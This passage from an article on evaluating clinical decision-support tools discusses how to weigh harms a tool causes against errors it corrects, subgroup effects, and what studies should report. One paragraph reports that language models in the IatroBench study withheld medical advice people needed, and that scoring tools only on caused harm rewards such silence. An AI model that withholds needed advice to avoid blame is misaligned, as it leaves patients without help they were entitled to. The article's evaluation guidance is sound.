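Net gain and net benefit both treat a negative switch as cancelling a positive one of the same size. Many people would object to this because a tool that causes a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis leaves the patient worse off, whereas a tool that fails to correct a wrong diagnosis does not.

There are good reasons to give the first kind of harm more weight. Medicine has long had a rule against inflicting harm, and a hospital that installs a tool is more directly responsible for errors the tool causes than for errors that were already happening. Patients expect that new equipment will not lead their doctor to abandon a correct decision, and they may lose trust in both the doctor and the equipment if it does. Harmed patients have also usually had no say in whether the doctor used the tool.

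On the other side, an error such as a missed cancer harms the patient just as much when no software was involved. A hospital also makes a choice when it rejects a tool that would have prevented more errors than it caused. Wu and colleagues make this case, arguing that safety includes preventing and removing harm as well as not inflicting it, and that critics of a tool should ask "compared with what?"

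Giving too much weight to the harm a tool causes can also lead to tools that are rarely blamed because they say very little. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six language models separately for harmful advice and for omitting advice the person needed. All six did some harm by omission. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful advice, 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omissions. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figures are open to doubt. In the cases Wu and colleagues tested, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors. A developer judged only on negative switches would have an incentive to make such omissions more common, since a tool that gives no advice rarely changes a correct decision.

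The disagreement matters less for some tools than for others. If a caused harm is *k* times as bad as an equal harm left uncorrected, and all errors are otherwise equally serious, a tool is worthwhile as long as *k* is less than the ratio of positive to negative switches.

| | Positive switches for each negative one |
|---|---|
| Tool A from the first section | 6 |
| Goddard's prescribing tool | 2.5 |
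| ILIAD and QMR | 2.0 |
| Tool B from the first section | 1.25 |

Someone who thinks caused harm is twice as bad would accept tool A and Goddard's tool, reject tool B and be undecided about the two diagnostic programs. The same method works with harm weights. In the worked example with a 10% threshold, the tool stops being worthwhile once *k* exceeds about 1.4. Reporting this limit seems better than building one view into the result, because readers can then apply their own.

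Studies without a control group also call for caution, because clinicians may correct some errors just by looking at a case again, which can make a tool seem better than it is. Requiring clearly more positive than negative switches gives some protection against this.

### Who gains and who loses

A tool can help some patients and harm others. If nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group, every patient faces the same odds, and a tool that improves those odds is easier to justify. That argument fails when the patients harmed could have been identified beforehand.

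Suppose a tool produces 62 positive and 32 negative switches in 1,000 patients.

| | 900 patients like those in the training data | 100 patients unlike them | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive switches | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Negative switches | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Net gain | +4.4 points | −10 points | +3.0 points |

Although the overall gain is 3 points, the smaller group of 100 patients has a large loss. The hospital could stop using the tool for those patients, which would prevent their loss without reducing the larger group's gain and raise the overall gain to 4 points. It can do this only if an evaluation has reported the groups separately and included enough patients from the smaller one.

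A tool's effect can also depend on which clinician uses it. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, treatment accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants when harmful predictions were shown, compared with 10 points among physicians, though the researchers did not test that difference statistically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, so two patients with the same scan and the same AI output could receive different diagnoses. In the pathology experiment, less experienced readers gained 10 points from the AI and senior readers gained 3. A hospital would therefore benefit more than the average if junior staff read most of its slides, and less if it relied on senior staff.

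### What an evaluation should report

Few studies report enough for a reader to carry out the steps above. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, recommend reporting net benefit for any model that supports medical decisions. A study of how clinicians respond to advice should also include:

- the number of cases for every combination of right or wrong first decision, advice and final decision, so that readers can calculate the correction and loss rates themselves
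- separate counts of disease found, disease lost, false alarms removed and false alarms created, with the share of patients who had the disease in the study and the share expected in practice
- how often the advice was wrong, whether the researchers chose that rate, and the tool's error rate in ordinary use
- how often clinicians changed their minds in both directions when they answered twice without advice
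- the accuracy of clinicians alone, the tool alone and clinicians with the tool, and the time each took
- the change in net benefit over a range of thresholds set in advance, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated answers by the same clinicians and repeated use of the same cases
- a description of the most serious negative switches and the most serious errors corrected, since an average can hide both
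- results for groups of patients and clinicians who might respond differently, with the number in each group
- a second measurement after clinicians have used the tool for several months, and after any major update
- what happened to the patients, if the tool was in use on real ones.
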